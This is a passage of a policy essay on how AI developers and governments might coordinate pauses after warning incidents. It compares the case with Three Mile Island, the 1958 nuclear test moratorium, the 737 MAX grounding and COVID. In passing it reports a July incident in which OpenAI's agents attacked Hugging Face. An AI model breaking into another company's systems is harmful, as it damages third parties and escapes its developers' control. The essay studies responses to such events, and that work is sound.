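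| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means able to replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers in important fields. The promise in the second row can work in an assurance game, because Anthropic commits to being as careful as its competitors if they are all careful. But that promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless, and the promise in the first row no longer applies if the race is close. So neither promise requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with one careless developer, which is when a joint halt would be most useful.

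*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic had told investors it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, based on what it expected from future models. The threshold is meant to match the definition of "highly capable". But OpenAI's models were about as strong as Anthropic's, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no other developer would soon reach that level.

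The announcement also shows how hard it is to define a trigger. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, caused largely by AI. METR calculated from Anthropic's unredacted figures that progress had reached 1.97 times the normal pace by mid-July. METR thought the threshold might already have been crossed, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it hadn't. A rival checking whether Anthropic was keeping its promise would have had even less information, because the company had withheld some of its forecasts.

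Anthropic was more cautious than its promises required. Its policy says it might pause in other situations too, and it did so in the summer and in November, even though the promise had ended. It delayed its next model's pretraining and also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But rivals can't plan around such pauses, because the company starts and ends them as it sees fit.

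Developers also began asking for arrangements that all of them could rely on. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, and planned to help build the systems for doing so. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. After its own incidents, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". By December, the companies had agreed to hire auditors, but they still had no rule requiring one company to pause when another company's model failed.

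### Why preparation matters

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an incident is useful only to people who are ready for it. Their example is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The terrorists were based mainly in Afghanistan, but the United States later toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some American officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. Politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if people in several governments had prepared in advance.

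The Iraq example also shows that people with a plan ready may want something that has little to do with the incident. They may even want the opposite of a halt. A defence ministry that already hoped to build large numbers of hacking agents, for example, could have used the July attack to ask for more money.

Others have since proposed preparing for AI incidents by publishing predictions of what warnings might look like and committing in advance to a response. Governments often find it easier to respond to a visible failure than to a forecast, but they may still respond badly. A commitment made calmly beforehand could protect them from panic or wishful thinking. For example, developers could have agreed in January 2026 that if any company's agents broke into another company, they would all stop the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for 30 days. They could then have argued about the cause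 in July with the pause already in place.

Anyone who has prepared to act on a warning has a motive to see one in ambiguous evidence. Sceptics already suspect AI companies and safety researchers of exaggerating. A precise trigger in the agreement, such as a break-in that the victim confirms, would leave less room for exaggeration and suspicion.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped from a reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted, although little radiation got out. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island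 found that engineers at the manufacturer had urged clearer instructions for operators, but that their warning never reached other plants.

The federal regulator acted first, and within about two months it had ordered the manufacturer's other reactors to stay shut until their owners made improvements. This was much like the third step of Alaga and Schuett's plan, and the similar reactors were easy to identify.

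In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. Every American company that operated a nuclear plant joined. The institute keeps its reports confidential, but the chief executives learned one another's grades at a yearly meeting, and a poor grade could raise a plant's insurance costs. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the institute, explains that the companies accepted this scrutiny because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all.

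Some members still resisted. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner changed little. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top two executives soon left. Peer pressure evidently worked better once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

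AI developers also depend on each other's safety to some extent, since an attack by one company's agents brings suspicion on the rest. But most of the electricity companies had regional monopolies, so a careful company did not lose customers to a careless one. They also had to run their plants better, rather than stop building more powerful ones. Their example is encouraging for shared inspections and reports of near misses, but it is much weaker evidence about whether competitors would halt together.

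### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear powers were much fiercer rivals. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as expected. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Within weeks, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept testing for more than four years.

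The Soviet Union was the first to announce, in March 1958, that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and it asked the United States and Britain to follow. It had just finished a series of tests, while the Americans and British were about to start theirs, so those two countries refused and the Soviets later resumed testing. That summer, scientists from both sides agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect most explosions. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year once negotiations began on 31 October. The Soviets tested twice more in early November, after which all three countries stopped.

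The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in 1958 through separate declarations, with no treaty and no inspectors. France had promised nothing and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It exploded more than 50 bombs in about two months, including the largest ever, and must have begun preparing well before the announcement. The United States resumed testing, underground, two weeks after the first Soviet test.

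The moratorium had lasted almost three years, longer than any pause in AI development so far. Each side could usually tell whether the other was testing, but not whether it was preparing to test. A pause in AI training would have the same weakness if developers kept improving their algorithms.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the United States and the Soviet Union and gave them a new reason to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. They still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow each year to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself, and left out underground tests. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere,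 France until 1974 and China until 1980. Their refusal did not undo the ban, probably because they were too far behind to threaten the superpowers' lead.

Rivals with no common authority can keep a limited agreement for decades if violations are easy to see, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the 1963 test ban treaty. But a nuclear explosion is far easier to detect than a training run, and the treaty did not end the arms race. Both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. Developers could similarly keep an agreement not to release dangerous AI models while training more powerful models for their own use.

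### The grounding of the 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. Within weeks, investigators and Boeing knew that an automatic system had been pushing the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the agency estimated in one analysis that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

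China's regulator grounded the planes the next day, and Indonesia's soon followed. Britain and the European Union grounded them on 12 March, before anyone had shown that the two crashes had the same cause. The FAA let them keep flying, saying it had found no basis for grounding them. On 13 March, Canada cited satellite data suggesting that the two flights had behaved similarly, and the United States grounded the planes a few hours later.

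A nearly worldwide halt therefore took three days and needed no new agreement. Each regulator already had the power to ground the aircraft and close its airspace to it, and anyone could check compliance on a flight-tracking website. Each grounding also made the regulators that had not yet acted look more reckless. This supports the argument for preparation. But the regulators had the same powers after the first crash, when the fault was already known, and they did not ground the aircraft until a second crash had killed another 157 people.

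The regulators weren't competing to fly the 737 MAX, and airlines could use other planes. The halt also covered only one model from one company. Airbus kept building its competing aircraft, and Boeing kept making the 737 MAX until January 2020, parking the planes it couldn't deliver. A similar response in AI would have been for governments to take GPT-5.6 Sol off the market in July while OpenAI trained its successor and Anthropic carried on as before.

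### Whether COVID is a bad omen

In 2022, Soares argued that if the world couldn't ban gain-of-function research after the COVID pandemic killed millions, it would not manage the much harder task of restricting AI. Some experts had long worried that a laboratory accident, especially one involving gain-of-function research, could start a pandemic. In early 2021, Soares had advised people worried about AI to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI. By 2022 he thought those efforts had achieved almost nothing.

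The comparison matters because dangerous virus research looks much easier to restrict than AI. Few scientists do it, governments pay for much of it, and no industry depends on it. AI companies earn enormous sums, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is harder to follow. If governments fail to restrict dangerous virus research, they seem likely to fail with AI too.

Critics replied that governments have acted on other threats, sometimes before any disaster. Governments fixed computers before the year 2000, paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and tracked asteroids that might hit the Earth. The critics thought a government's response depends on things like how suddenly the harm arrives, whether it threatens the decision-makers, and whether a workable remedy is ready. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments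 would have to do better than they ever have. The pandemic was a chance to see whether outside advisers could get governments to improve that much.

One failure is still weak evidence. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that governments could restrict AI after a clear incident. Governments without this ability would certainly have failed to restrict virus research, but even capable ones might have failed half the time. The failure should then lower your estimate to about 18%.

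COVID was also an unclear warning. Researchers still dispute whether a laboratory accident caused it, whereas nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The response to COVID has been a little stronger than it looked in 2022. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to end public funding of gain-of-function research, although other countries had done little to coordinate with it. Even this limited response took about five years, and Amodei thinks far more dangerous agents could arrive within a year of the July attack.

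Another reader suggested in 2022 that a warning might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down even without government action, which might give safety researchers a couple of extra years. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work before any government made them, but only for weeks at a time.
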